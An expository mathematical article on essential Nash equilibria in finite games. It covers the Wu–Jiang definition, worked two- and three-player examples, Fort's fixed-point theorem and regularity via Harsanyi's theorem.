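# Essential equilibria: when every nearby game has a nearby equilibrium

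## Finite games, Nash equilibria and the distance between games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody would do better by changing only their own strategy. If the payoffs change slightly, an equilibrium may stay where it was, shift a little, or disappear and leave no equilibrium nearby. In 1962, the mathematicians Wu Wen-Tsün and Jiang Jia-He called an equilibrium essential if every game with close enough payoffs has an equilibrium near it.

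The question matters in practice because nobody knows the payoffs of a real game exactly. *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) gives the example of the players' aversion to risk. Modellers calibrate such parameters from data, and errors in the estimates carry over to the equilibria. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, raise the same concern about machine learning, where incomplete observations or a shift in the distribution of the data can make the payoffs slightly wrong. In ecology, *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) matches stable coexistence in an ecological model with an equilibrium of a game. It calls an equilibrium "payoff-robust" if the game still has an equilibrium nearby after any small change in payoffs. An equilibrium without that property is a poor basis for prediction, since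 an error too small to notice could mean that the real game has no equilibrium near it.

### Strategies, payoffs and best replies

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of possible actions, called pure strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently, and each combination of choices gives every player a numerical payoff. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A pure strategy counts as the mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on it. A strategy profile lists one strategy, pure or mixed, for each player.

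When players mix, a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations of pure strategies, each weighted by the probability that the players' separate lotteries produce it. Averaging makes sense because payoffs measure utility on the scale John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constructed in 1944, on which a player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value.

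Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, work through a game in which two players each have two pure strategies. Player 1 picks the row, Player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching strategies. At (T, L), Player 2 would rather play R; at (T, R), Player 1 would rather play B; at (B, R), Player 2 would rather play L; and at (B, L), Player 1 would rather play T. So in any equilibrium, at least one player must mix.

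Let $x$ be the probability that Player 1 plays T, and $y$ the probability that Player 2 plays L. Player 1's expected payoff is $2y$ from T and $1-y$ from B. A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. Player 1's best reply is therefore T if $y > 1/3$ and B if $y < 1/3$. At $y = 1/3$ the two payoffs are equal, so every mixture of T and B is a best reply. Player 2's expected payoff is $1-x$ from L and $x$ from R, so the best reply is L if $x < 1/2$, R if $x > 1/2$, and any mixture of the two if $x = 1/2$.

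A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, showed that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when each pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best pure strategy against the others' strategies. This condition is often easier to check. Here only $x = 1/2$, $y = 1/3$ satisfies it, with expected payoffs of 2/3 for Player 1 and 1/2 for Player 2.

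Player 1 is indifferent between T and B, so Player 1's own payoffs give no reason to mix them in exactly the proportions that keep Player 2 indifferent. John Harsanyi's 1973 explanation, which Hillas and Kohlberg recount, relies on small payoff errors. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly at random and only that player sees the variation. Then, with probability 1, each player has a single best reply and plays it without randomizing. The other players can only assign probabilities to what that player will do, and these probabilities lie close to a mixed equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi showed that every equilibrium satisfying a smoothness condition called regularity arises in this way. In his interpretation, a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do.

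### A game as a point in space

Once the players and their strategies are fixed, a game is a list of payoffs. The game above has eight payoffs, so it is a point in eight-dimensional Euclidean space. With $n$ players who have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ pure strategies, the list has $n \times m_1 \times \cdots \times m_n$ entries, which comes to 81 for three players with three strategies each. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, takes what he calls a global perspective, in which all games of a given size form one linear space. A payoff perturbation moves a game to a nearby point in that space.

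The distance between two games is the largest difference between corresponding payoffs. If Player 1's payoff at (T, L) rises from 2 to 2.1 and nothing else changes, the new game is at distance 0.1 from the old one. Player 1 is now indifferent when $2.1y = 1-y$, so $y$ falls from about 0.333 to about 0.323. Player 2's payoffs have not changed, so $x$ stays at 1/2. The old profile is no longer an equilibrium, but the new game has an equilibrium close to it.

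The same reasoning applies when all eight payoffs change at once, each by at most some $\delta$ smaller than 1/2. T has an advantage of 2 over B against L, and B has an advantage of 1 over T against R. Each advantage is a difference of two payoffs, so it changes by at most $2\delta$. The equilibrium value of $y$ is B's advantage divided by the sum of the two advantages, so it lies between $(1-2\delta)/3$ and $(1+2\delta)/3$. A similar calculation for Player 2 puts $x$ between $1/2-\delta$ and $1/2+\delta$. The answer to the opening question is therefore yes for this equilibrium, and payoff errors of at most 0.01 move neither probability by more than 0.01.

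Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2013), in *Approximation results for discontinuous games with an application to equilibrium refinement*, measure the distance between games by the largest payoff difference over all players, as here. Carbonell-Nicolau (2010), in *Essential equilibria in normal-form games*, adds up each player's largest payoff difference. With $n$ players, the sum is at least the maximum and at most $n$ times the maximum, so a sequence of games that converges under one measure also converges under the other.

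If no payoff differs by more than $\delta$ between two games, then no expected payoff under mixed strategies does either, because an expected payoff is an average of payoffs. A player's incentives depend on the slope of the payoff function. In a finite game the slopes are themselves differences of payoffs, so a small perturbation cannot change them by much. Lotidis and colleagues point out that with a continuum of actions, a payoff function can change by a tiny amount everywhere while its slope changes a great deal.

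### Equilibria as fixed points

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. Nash equilibria are fixed points of the map that sends each profile to the set of all best replies to it, in the sense that each equilibrium belongs to its own image. The drawback is that this image contains several profiles whenever a player has more than one best reply. Nash's 1951 paper replaced this map with a continuous one that sends each profile to a single profile.

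Take a profile $s$ and a player $i$. For each pure strategy $a$ of that player, let $g_i(a)$ be the amount the player would gain by switching to $a$ while the others stay put, or zero if the switch would bring no gain. The map raises the probability of each strategy by its gain and then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

$$s_i'(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + g_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b)}$$

At (T, L) in the example, Player 1 cannot gain by switching. Player 2 would gain 1 by switching to R, so R's weight rises from 0 to 1, the total weight becomes 2, and rescaling gives L and R probability one half each. At the equilibrium, all gains are zero and the probabilities stay the same.

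The map leaves no other profile unchanged. Among the pure strategies that a player uses, at least one earns no more than the player's current average. Its gain is zero, so the numerator in the formula is its old probability. If the map leaves that probability unchanged, the denominator must equal 1, so all of the player's gains are zero. When this holds for every player, nobody can improve by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium.

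Existence now follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from a closed ball, or any set of the same shape, to itself. The set of strategy profiles has that shape, so every finite game, including every game near a given one, has at least one Nash equilibrium.

The map also varies continuously with the payoffs, because if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, then no gain changes by more than $2\delta$. Whether an equilibrium survives thus becomes a topological question about whether a fixed point persists when the map changes slightly.

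### What can happen to the equilibria when payoffs change

The equilibrium correspondence sends each game $g$ to the set $E(g)$ of its Nash equilibria. It is a correspondence rather than a function because a game may have more than one equilibrium. Continuity of a correspondence consists of two separate properties, and the equilibrium correspondence has only one of them.

Upper hemicontinuity rules out equilibria that come from nowhere. It requires that, for any open set containing all of $E(g)$, however tightly it fits, every game close enough to $g$ has all its equilibria inside that set. The main step in the proof is to show that limits of equilibria are equilibria. Suppose that games $g_1, g_2, \dots$ converge to $g$, that $s^k$ is an equilibrium of $g_k$, and that the profiles $s^k$ converge to $s$. Write $u_i^k$ for player $i$'s expected payoff in $g_k$, and $u_i$ for the same player's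 expected payoff in $g$. For any alternative strategy $r_i$,

$$u_i^k(s^k) \ge u_i^k(r_i, s_{-i}^k),$$

where $s_{-i}^k$ stands for the strategies of the other players. The left side converges to $u_i(s)$, because $u_i^k$ differs from $u_i$ by at most the distance between the games and $u_i$ is continuous. The right side converges to $u_i(r_i, s_{-i})$ for the same reason. Weak inequalities survive limits, so $r_i$ is no improvement on $s_i$ in $g$, and $s$ is an equilibrium of $g$.

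Suppose upper hemicontinuity failed. Then some sequence of games converging to $g$ would have equilibria that all lie outside some open set containing $E(g)$. The set of profiles is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of these equilibria would converge, and its limit would also lie outside the open set. But the limit is an equilibrium of $g$, a contradiction. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean describe this classic result as the archetype of all approximation theorems of its kind, and note that it relies on continuous payoff functions, which finite games always have.

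If a game $g$ has only one equilibrium, every nearby game has an equilibrium close to that one. The nearby game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and that equilibrium must lie close to $E(g)$, which here contains a single profile. The two-by-two example is a case of this, and its explicit bounds quantify the result.

The guarantee is weaker when $g$ has several equilibria, because *some* equilibrium of $g$ has an equilibrium of the perturbed game near it, but a particular one may not. The smallest example has one player and two actions, A and B, each with payoff 1. Both actions are equally good, so every probability $p$ of playing A, from 0 to 1, gives an equilibrium. If the payoff of A rises to $1+\delta$, for any positive $\delta$, the only equilibrium is $p = 1$. If it falls to $1-\delta$, the only equilibrium is $p = 0$. After either change, the only equilibrium is at distance 1/2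 from the even mixture $p = 1/2$. The pure choice of A remains an equilibrium after the first change but not after the second.

Lower hemicontinuity fails here. It requires that, whenever an open set contains an equilibrium of $g$, every game close enough to $g$ also has an equilibrium in that set. Carbonell-Nicolau remarks that this is the condition for all the equilibria of a game to be essential. No single equilibrium of the tied game meets the requirement, but the whole interval from 0 to 1 does, because every nearby game has an equilibrium in it. Later work on connected sets of equilibria, called components, starts from that observation.

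Ties can have the same effect between two players. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, both players receive 1 if they choose $(a, \alpha)$ and 0 otherwise. The profile $(b, \beta)$ is an equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 0 by changing strategy alone, but Nash called it "an example of instability" without defining the term. If Player 1 instead receives a small positive amount $\delta$ at $(a, \beta)$, then $a$ is strictly better than $b$ whatever Player 2 does. Player 2's best response is then $\alpha$, so $(a, \alpha)$ is the only equilibrium.

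To avoid such losses, *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* recommends studying approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small tolerance by deviating. When A pays $1+\delta$ and B pays 1, the even mixture earns the player only $\delta/2$ less than A, so it remains an approximate equilibrium for any tolerance above $\delta/2$. With suitable tolerances, the method recovers all the equilibria of the limit game, including those that nearby games lack. This helps an analyst who fears overlooking an equilibrium because of estimation error, but it doesn't distinguish equilibria that survive small changes in payoffs from those that don't. Wu and Jiang kept exact equilibria and used nearby games to make that distinction.

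## The Wu–Jiang definition, tested on small games

Wu and Jiang published their definition in "Essential equilibrium points of n-person non-cooperative games", a paper in *Scientia Sinica*. M. K. Fort had already used the word "essential" in 1950, calling a fixed point of a continuous map essential if every map close enough to the original has a fixed point near that point.

### The definition

Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, a lecture course at KTH in Stockholm, restates the definition with two distances. The distance between two games with the same players and strategies is the largest difference between corresponding payoffs, as before. The distance between two strategy profiles is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities. An equilibrium $s$ of a finite game $g$ is essential if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every game at distance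 less than $\delta$ from $g$ has an equilibrium at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from $s$.

In this definition, $\delta$ may depend on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the nearby equilibrium may depend on the nearby game. An essential equilibrium can therefore move in different directions under different payoff changes. The strategically robust equilibria of Lotidis and colleagues meet a stricter condition, since $s$ itself must remain an equilibrium.

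To show that $s$ is not essential, it is enough to find one $\varepsilon$ and a sequence of games that converge to $g$ and have no equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. One well-chosen payoff change, made smaller and smaller, can produce such a sequence. A proof that $s$ is essential has to cover every small change, including changes to all the payoffs at once.

Carbonell-Nicolau (2014), in *On essential, (strictly) perfect equilibria*, states the same condition using open sets. For any open set around $s$, every game close enough to $g$ must have an equilibrium in that set. The two versions are equivalent because any open set around $s$ contains all the profiles within some distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$, and those profiles form an open set. Wu and Jiang's definition applies this condition to a single equilibrium of $g$, while lower hemicontinuity of the equilibrium correspondence at $g$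 requires it for every equilibrium of $g$.

An essential game is a game whose equilibria are all essential. For each $\varepsilon$, a single $\delta$ works for all the equilibria of such a game, even if there are infinitely many. Neumann (2020) proves this in *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* for games with a continuum of players, but the argument works for finite games too. Fix $\varepsilon$. Because $E(g)$ is closed and bounded, it contains finitely many equilibria $s^1, \dots, s^k$ such that every equilibrium of $g$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of one of them. For each $s^j$, choose $\delta_j$ so that every game within $\delta_j$ of $g$ has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon/2$ of $s^j$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest of these numbers. Then for each equilibrium of $g$, every game within $\delta$ of $g$ has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of it. By upper hemicontinuity,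 games close enough to $g$ also have no equilibria far from $E(g)$. The essential games are therefore exactly the games at which the set of equilibria varies continuously with the payoffs.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Player 1 wins if the two coins match and Player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

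In the only equilibrium, both players choose Heads with probability 1/2. Now raise Player 1's payoff at (Heads, Heads) from 1 to $1+\delta$, and let $q$ be the probability that Player 2 plays Heads. Player 1 expects $(1+\delta)q - (1-q)$ from Heads and $1 - 2q$ from Tails. These are equal when

$$q = \frac{2}{4+\delta},$$

which is about 0.488 when $\delta = 0.1$. Player 2's payoffs have not changed, so Player 1 still plays Heads with probability 1/2. The bonus goes to Player 1, yet Player 2's behaviour is what moves, because only a lower chance of Heads from Player 2 can keep Player 1 indifferent. The old profile is no longer an equilibrium. Against an even mixture, Player 1 would now earn $\delta/2$ from Heads and nothing from Tails.

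This covers only one direction of change. If each of the eight payoffs changes by at most $\delta$, with $\delta < 1$, the calculation from the earlier two-by-two example shows that both players' probabilities of Heads stay between $1/2 - \delta/2$ and $1/2 + \delta/2$. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, taking $\delta = 2\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition, so the equilibrium is essential.

### An equilibrium that a small bonus removes

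Nash's example of instability, with new labels, gives the opposite result.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, (T, L) and (B, R). Adding any $\delta > 0$ to Player 1's payoff at (T, R) leaves only (T, L). The distance from (B, R) to (T, L) is 1, because each player's probabilities switch entirely from one strategy to the other. So no $\delta$ satisfies the definition for $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and (B, R) is not essential.

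Dán uses a different perturbation of the same game, in which both players lose a small amount at (B, R). Again, (T, L) is the only equilibrium left. If both players instead gain $\delta$ at (B, R), that profile remains an equilibrium, and the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player uses the first strategy with probability $\delta/(1+\delta)$. But (B, R) is still not essential, because the definition requires every nearby game to have an equilibrium close to it.

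The equilibrium (T, L) is essential because a player who deviates unilaterally loses 1, and changing each payoff by less than 1/2 cannot turn that loss into a gain. The game thus has one essential equilibrium but is not an essential game.

Like (B, R), any equilibrium that puts positive probability on a weakly dominated strategy fails to be essential. Such a strategy never does better than some other strategy of the same player and sometimes does worse. Lowering all its payoffs by a small $\delta$ makes it strictly worse than that other strategy, whatever the opponents do. Every equilibrium of the new game then gives it probability zero, so none is close to the original equilibrium.

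### Constant payoffs

If every combination of strategies gives the same payoffs, and at least one player has two or more strategies, then every profile is an equilibrium but none is essential, for the same reason as in the one-player tie between A and B. In any profile, a player with at least two strategies uses some pure strategy $c$ with probability at most 1/2. If that player gets a bonus of $\delta > 0$ for playing $c$, they play it with probability 1 in every equilibrium of the new game, however small $\delta$ is.

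A game with constant payoffs has neighbours with every equilibrium set possible for a game of its size. Multiplying the payoffs of any other game of that size by a tiny positive number and adding them to the constant payoffs gives a neighbour with the same equilibria as the other game, because neither step changes anyone's best replies. A two-by-two game with constant payoffs therefore has neighbours whose only equilibrium is (T, L), others whose only equilibrium is (B, R), and others whose only equilibrium is the mixed one of matching pennies.

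### Games with a single equilibrium

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, which is enough to show that the equilibrium is essential. If $s$ is the only equilibrium of $g$, then all equilibria of a nearby game are close to $s$ because the equilibrium correspondence is upper hemicontinuous, and at least one exists by Nash's theorem. Neumann derives the same corollary for mean field games.

This argument doesn't establish how large $\delta$ is. If a single player receives 1 from A and 0.999 from B, choosing A is the unique equilibrium and hence essential, but lowering A's payoff by 0.002 makes B the only equilibrium. An essential equilibrium can therefore be useless to an analyst whose payoff estimates are off by more than $\delta$.

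The argument also allows a nearby game to have several equilibria, provided they all lie close to $s$. M. J. M. Jansen ruled this out for two players in *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981), showing that every game close enough to a two-player game with a unique equilibrium also has a unique equilibrium. Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, shows that it can happen with three players, using an example supplied by Eilon Solan. In Solan's game, Player 1 chooses T or B, Player 2 chooses L or R, and Player 3 chooses West or East.

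| | L, West | R, West | L, East | R, East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, $1-\eta$ | 1, 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

T, L and West are the players' first strategies, and B, R and East are their second. When $\eta = 0$, Player 2 wants to differ from Player 1, Player 3 from Player 2, and Player 1 from Player 3, except that nobody gains by deviating from (T, L, West). With two strategies each, the three players cannot all differ in this way, which rules out any other equilibrium in which someone plays a pure strategy. If all three mix, playing B, R and East with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, then Player 1 is indifferent only if $y(1-z) = z$, which makes $y$ larger than $z$. The corresponding conditions for the other two players make $z$ larger than $x$ and $x$ larger than $y$. These three inequalities cannot all hold, so (T, L, West)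 is the only equilibrium.

If $\eta$ is positive, there are infinitely many equilibria. Players 2 and 3 keep their first strategies, and Player 1 can play B with any probability up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$. Player 1 is indifferent between T and B, and Player 2 still prefers L. Player 3 now loses $\eta$ by switching to East when Player 1 plays T. If B is rare enough, that loss outweighs the gain from switching when Player 1 plays B. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 1/11, so all these equilibria lie within 0.091 of the old one.

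If the payoff changes in the other direction, so that Player 3 receives 1.01 instead of 1 at (T, L, East), the three indifference conditions give a single equilibrium, with $x \approx 0.052$, $y \approx 0.058$ and $z \approx 0.055$. Each probability moves more than five times as far as the payoff. For a small increase $\kappa$, $x$ is close to $\sqrt{\kappa/3}$, so $\delta$ has to shrink roughly with the square of $\varepsilon$, whereas in matching pennies it shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Both equilibria are essential because the definition doesn't limit how fast an equilibrium moves as payoffs change.

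Viossat traces the difference between two-player and three-player games to unused best replies. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every pure best reply is played with positive probability. In a two-player game, a unique equilibrium is always quasi-strict. The unique equilibrium of the three-player game above is not, because at $\eta = 0$ each player has an unused strategy that gives the same payoff as the one in use.

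If $s$ is the unique equilibrium and is quasi-strict, then after a small enough payoff change, the strategies it uses still have positive probability in every equilibrium, and the strategies that were strictly worse remain strictly worse. All equilibria of a nearby game therefore use the same strategies as $s$ and are quasi-strict too. If a nearby two-player game had two equilibria, each player's indifference conditions would hold along the whole straight line through them, because these conditions are linear in the other player's probabilities. Profiles further out on the line would remain equilibria until some probability reached zero or an unused strategy became a best reply. The profile at that point would still be an equilibrium, because limits of equilibria are equilibria, but it would either use fewer strategies than $s$ or have an unused best reply. Neither is possible, so the nearby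 game has only one equilibrium.

With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so the straight-line argument no longer works. Viossat gets a result for any number of players by using correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of pure strategies at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. The conditions on the mediator's probabilities are linear for any number of players. If a game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so does every game close enough to it.

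### Looking for ties

In all these examples, whether an equilibrium is essential depends on its ties, the cases in which a player has several best replies. This suggests testing an equilibrium by breaking each tie, adding a small amount to the payoff of one of the tied strategies, and checking whether the new game has an equilibrium close by.

If there are no ties, the equilibrium is strict and therefore essential. Let $m$ be the smallest loss any player suffers by deviating alone to another pure strategy. If each payoff changes by less than $m/2$, every such deviation is still unprofitable, so the same profile remains an equilibrium.

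When a small change in payoffs breaks a tie between one player's strategies, the other players can sometimes restore it by adjusting their probabilities. In matching pennies, a bonus of $\delta$ for Player 1 breaks the tie between Heads and Tails, and Player 2 restores it by playing Heads slightly less often. In Nash's example, paying Player 1 $\delta$ at (T, R) breaks the tie between T and B at (B, R). To restore it, Player 2 would have to play L with probability $-\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is negative, so the equilibrium disappears. With constant payoffs, if one strategy earns a bonus of $\delta$ whatever the other players do, they cannot offset it.

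A three-by-three game from Viossat's paper shows the test at work on several equilibria at once.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **M** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the three profiles on the diagonal. At (B, R), each player would lose 1 by deviating, so the equilibrium is essential. At (M, M), Player 1 could switch to B and still get 0. If both players' payoffs at (M, M) are lowered slightly, B becomes strictly better than M against every column, so that equilibrium vanishes and two remain. If the payoffs at (M, M) are raised instead, the game has four equilibria. At (T, L), Player 1 could also switch to B without loss, and a small increase in Player 1's payoff at (B, L) removes that equilibrium.

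One family of ever smaller perturbations with no equilibrium near the original proves that the original isn't essential. Passing such tests is weaker evidence, because other combinations of payoff changes remain untried. An equilibrium can be proved essential by showing that it is the game's only equilibrium or that it is regular, meaning that the equations that define it have a nonsingular matrix of partial derivatives there. For a regular equilibrium, the implicit function theorem gives a solution that moves continuously with the payoffs, and van Damme (1981), in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form*, proved that every regular equilibrium is essential.

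Regularity is sufficient but not necessary for essentiality. Every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, as van Damme notes in *Strategic Equilibrium*, so (T, L, West) in the three-player game isn't regular, but it is still essential. An equilibrium with an unused best reply can even satisfy the stronger condition of strong stability, which means that every nearby game has exactly one equilibrium close to it and that this equilibrium moves continuously with the payoffs. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* contains a three-player game in which two equilibria have unused best replies, but only one of the equilibria is strongly stable.

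## Why most finite games have only essential equilibria

In Nash's example of instability, (B, R) is not essential, but adding a small bonus for Player 1 at (T, R) produces a nearby game whose only equilibrium is essential. Building on Fort's work on fixed points, Wu and Jiang proved that arbitrarily close to every finite game there are games whose equilibria are all essential.

### Fort's theorem

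Fort took the distance between two continuous maps $f$ and $g$ to be the largest distance between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$. An essential map is one whose fixed points are all essential. The following map of the interval from 0 to 1 into itself isn't essential:

$$f(x) = x + (1-x)\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The fixed points of $f$ are 1/2 and 1. The one at 1/2 is not essential, because the graph touches the diagonal there without crossing it, and adding $\delta(1-x)$ for any $\delta > 0$ lifts it off the diagonal. The fixed point at 1 is essential. Since $f(0.9) = 0.916$, any map $g$ within 0.01 of $f$ has $g(0.9) > 0.9$, while $g(1)$ cannot exceed 1, so $g$ has a fixed point between 0.9 and 1. The same argument works with any number closer to 1 in place of 0.9, if $g$ is close enough to $f$. The lifted map has only the fixed point at 1, so it is an essential map close to $f$.

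Fort proved that on a compact space, the essential maps are dense among the continuous maps, meaning that every continuous map has essential maps arbitrarily close to it. A set of strategy profiles is compact if it is closed and bounded. Dán sketches how Wu and Jiang extended the theorem to games by identifying each game with its Nash map, the continuous map whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. Nearby games have nearby Nash maps, so an equilibrium is essential if it is an essential fixed point of the Nash map.

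Proving density takes more care, because the essential map that Fort's theorem gives near a game's Nash map need not be the Nash map of any game. It is safer to repeat the theorem's proof in the space of games.

### The argument for games

The argument uses the fact that the equilibrium correspondence has compact values and a closed graph. The graph is the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria, and it is closed because limits of equilibria are equilibria.

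The closed balls in the set of strategy profiles whose centres have rational coordinates and whose radii are rational form a countable list $B_1, B_2, \dots$. For each $j$, let $G_j$ be the set of games with at least one equilibrium in $B_j$. Each $G_j$ is closed, because if games in $G_j$ converge to $g$, their equilibria in $B_j$ have a subsequence that converges to a point of $B_j$, and that point is an equilibrium of $g$.

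The boundary of $G_j$ consists of the games in $G_j$ with games outside $G_j$ arbitrarily close to them. Suppose $g$ lies on none of these boundaries, and let $s$ be an equilibrium of $g$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some ball $B_j$ contains $s$ and lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. Then $g$ belongs to $G_j$ but not to its boundary, so every game close enough to $g$ also belongs to $G_j$ and has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Hence $s$ is essential. Since $s$ was arbitrary, the game $g$ is essential.

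The exceptional games all lie on the boundaries of the sets $G_j$. Each boundary is nowhere dense, meaning that every ball contains a smaller ball that misses it. Any ball around a boundary game contains a game outside $G_j$, and because $G_j$ is closed, a smaller ball around that game misses $G_j$ and its boundary. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is meagre, and the complement of a meagre set is residual. The essential games therefore form a residual set. By Baire's theorem, every residual set in a Euclidean space is dense, so the essential games are dense.

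The method relies on few properties specific to finite games. *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) extends Wu and Jiang's work to models in which both the strategy sets and the payoffs vary, and obtains similar results.

"Residual" is one meaning of "most", but a residual set can have low probability. For example, if we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length $0.01/2^k$ around the $k$-th, the union of these intervals is open and dense, hence residual. Its total length is at most 0.01, so a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 lands in it with probability at most 1%. Proving that a game with random payoffs is almost certain to be essential therefore takes a different argument, which starts from the equations that define an equilibrium.

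### Regular equilibria

At an equilibrium, each pure strategy is either unused or earns exactly what its owner earns on average. In symbols,

$$s_i(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\bigr] = 0$$

for every player $i$ and pure strategy $a$. For each player, one equation follows from the others and one probability follows from the rest. Dropping both for one strategy per player leaves as many equations as unknowns. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the remaining left-hand sides with respect to the remaining probabilities. An equilibrium is regular if this matrix is nonsingular there, meaning that its determinant isn't zero.

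Van Damme takes this definition from the economist Klaus Ritzberger. Ritzberger (1992) shows in *The Theory of Normal Form Games from the Differentiable Viewpoint* that regular equilibria defined this way have the same properties as under the earlier definitions.

In the first two-by-two game, where Player 1 plays T with probability $x$ and Player 2 plays L with probability $y$, the equations are

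$$x(1-x)(3y-1) = 0, \qquad y(1-y)(1-2x) = 0.$$

At the equilibrium $x = 1/2$, $y = 1/3$, the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3/4 \\ -4/9 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 1/3, so the equilibrium is regular. In Nash's example, the equations are $x(1-x)y = 0$ and $y(1-y)x = 0$. At (B, R), where both probabilities are zero, all four derivatives vanish and the equilibrium is irregular.

If player $i$ does not use strategy $a$, the factor $s_i(a)$ in the equation for $a$ is zero, so the only entry in that row of the Jacobian that can be nonzero is the derivative with respect to $s_i(a)$. This derivative equals the player's gain from switching to $a$. If $a$ is a best reply, that gain is zero, so the whole row is zero and the Jacobian is singular. Every regular equilibrium is therefore quasi-strict. At a strict equilibrium, dropping each player's used strategy leaves a diagonal matrix with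 negative diagonal entries, so every strict equilibrium is regular.

Essentiality now follows from the implicit function theorem. If the Jacobian is nonsingular at an equilibrium $s$ of $g$, then for every game near $g$ the equations have exactly one solution near $s$, and this solution moves continuously with the payoffs. The equations also have solutions that aren't equilibria, including every pure profile, so we must check that the nearby one is an equilibrium. Strategies used in $s$ still have positive probability, so by the equations they earn the average payoff. Strategies unused in $s$ earned strictly less than the average, because $s$ is quasi-strict, and they still do after a small change in the game, so by the equations their probabilities must be exactly zero. No player can therefore gain by deviating, so the nearby solution is an equilibrium.

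The theorem also gives the rate at which the equilibrium moves. When Player 1's payoff at (T, L) rises by $\delta$ in the two-by-two game, the first equation becomes $x(1-x)((3+\delta)y - 1) = 0$. Differentiating it at the equilibrium shows that $y$ falls at a rate of 1/9 per unit of $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the predicted fall is 0.0111 and the actual fall is 0.0108. A regular equilibrium moves at most in proportion to a small payoff change, whereas the equilibrium of Solan's three-player game moved in proportion to the square root of the change.

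According to *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020), a regular equilibrium also stays regular if one deletes unused strategies or adds new ones that are inferior replies to it. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) quotes van Damme as saying that regular equilibria "possess all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect".

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1973) proved in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* that almost all finite games are regular, meaning that all their equilibria are regular. Here, "almost all" means that, among games of a given size, the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero in the space of payoffs.

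The proof reverses the usual problem by finding the payoffs that make a given profile an equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, suppose both players mix, and we know $y$ and all of Player 1's payoffs except the one at (B, L). For Player 1 to be indifferent, the missing payoff must be $2 - (1-y)/y$, which is 0 when $y = 1/3$, as in the table. In the same way, $x$ and Player 2's other payoffs determine Player 2's payoff at (T, R). Two probabilities and six payoffs therefore determine all eight payoffs.

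With more players and strategies, Harsanyi first fixes which strategies the players use. The same construction then gives a smooth map between two spaces of equal dimension, and its Jacobian determinant is zero exactly where the equilibrium is irregular. By Sard's theorem, the map sends those points to a set of games with measure zero. If an unused strategy is also a best reply, the tie imposes an extra equation on the payoffs, so the games with such equilibria also form a set of measure zero. There are finitely many combinations of used strategies, so the union of these sets over all combinations still has measure zero.

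A limit argument shows that the exceptional set is closed. Suppose a sequence of irregular games converges to $g$, and choose an irregular equilibrium of each game. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of $g$. The determinant is continuous and is zero along the subsequence, so it is zero at the limit, and $g$ is also irregular.

Irregular games form a closed set of measure zero. If an analyst draws the payoffs from any probability distribution with a density, the game is therefore regular with probability 1, and all its equilibria are essential. Because the set is closed, a regular game stays regular after a small enough change in its payoffs. A set of measure zero contains no ball, so there are regular games arbitrarily close to every game, which implies Wu and Jiang's result that games with only essential equilibria are dense. But the games within 0.01 of an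 irregular game have positive volume, so an analyst whose payoff estimates could be off by that much can't ignore them.

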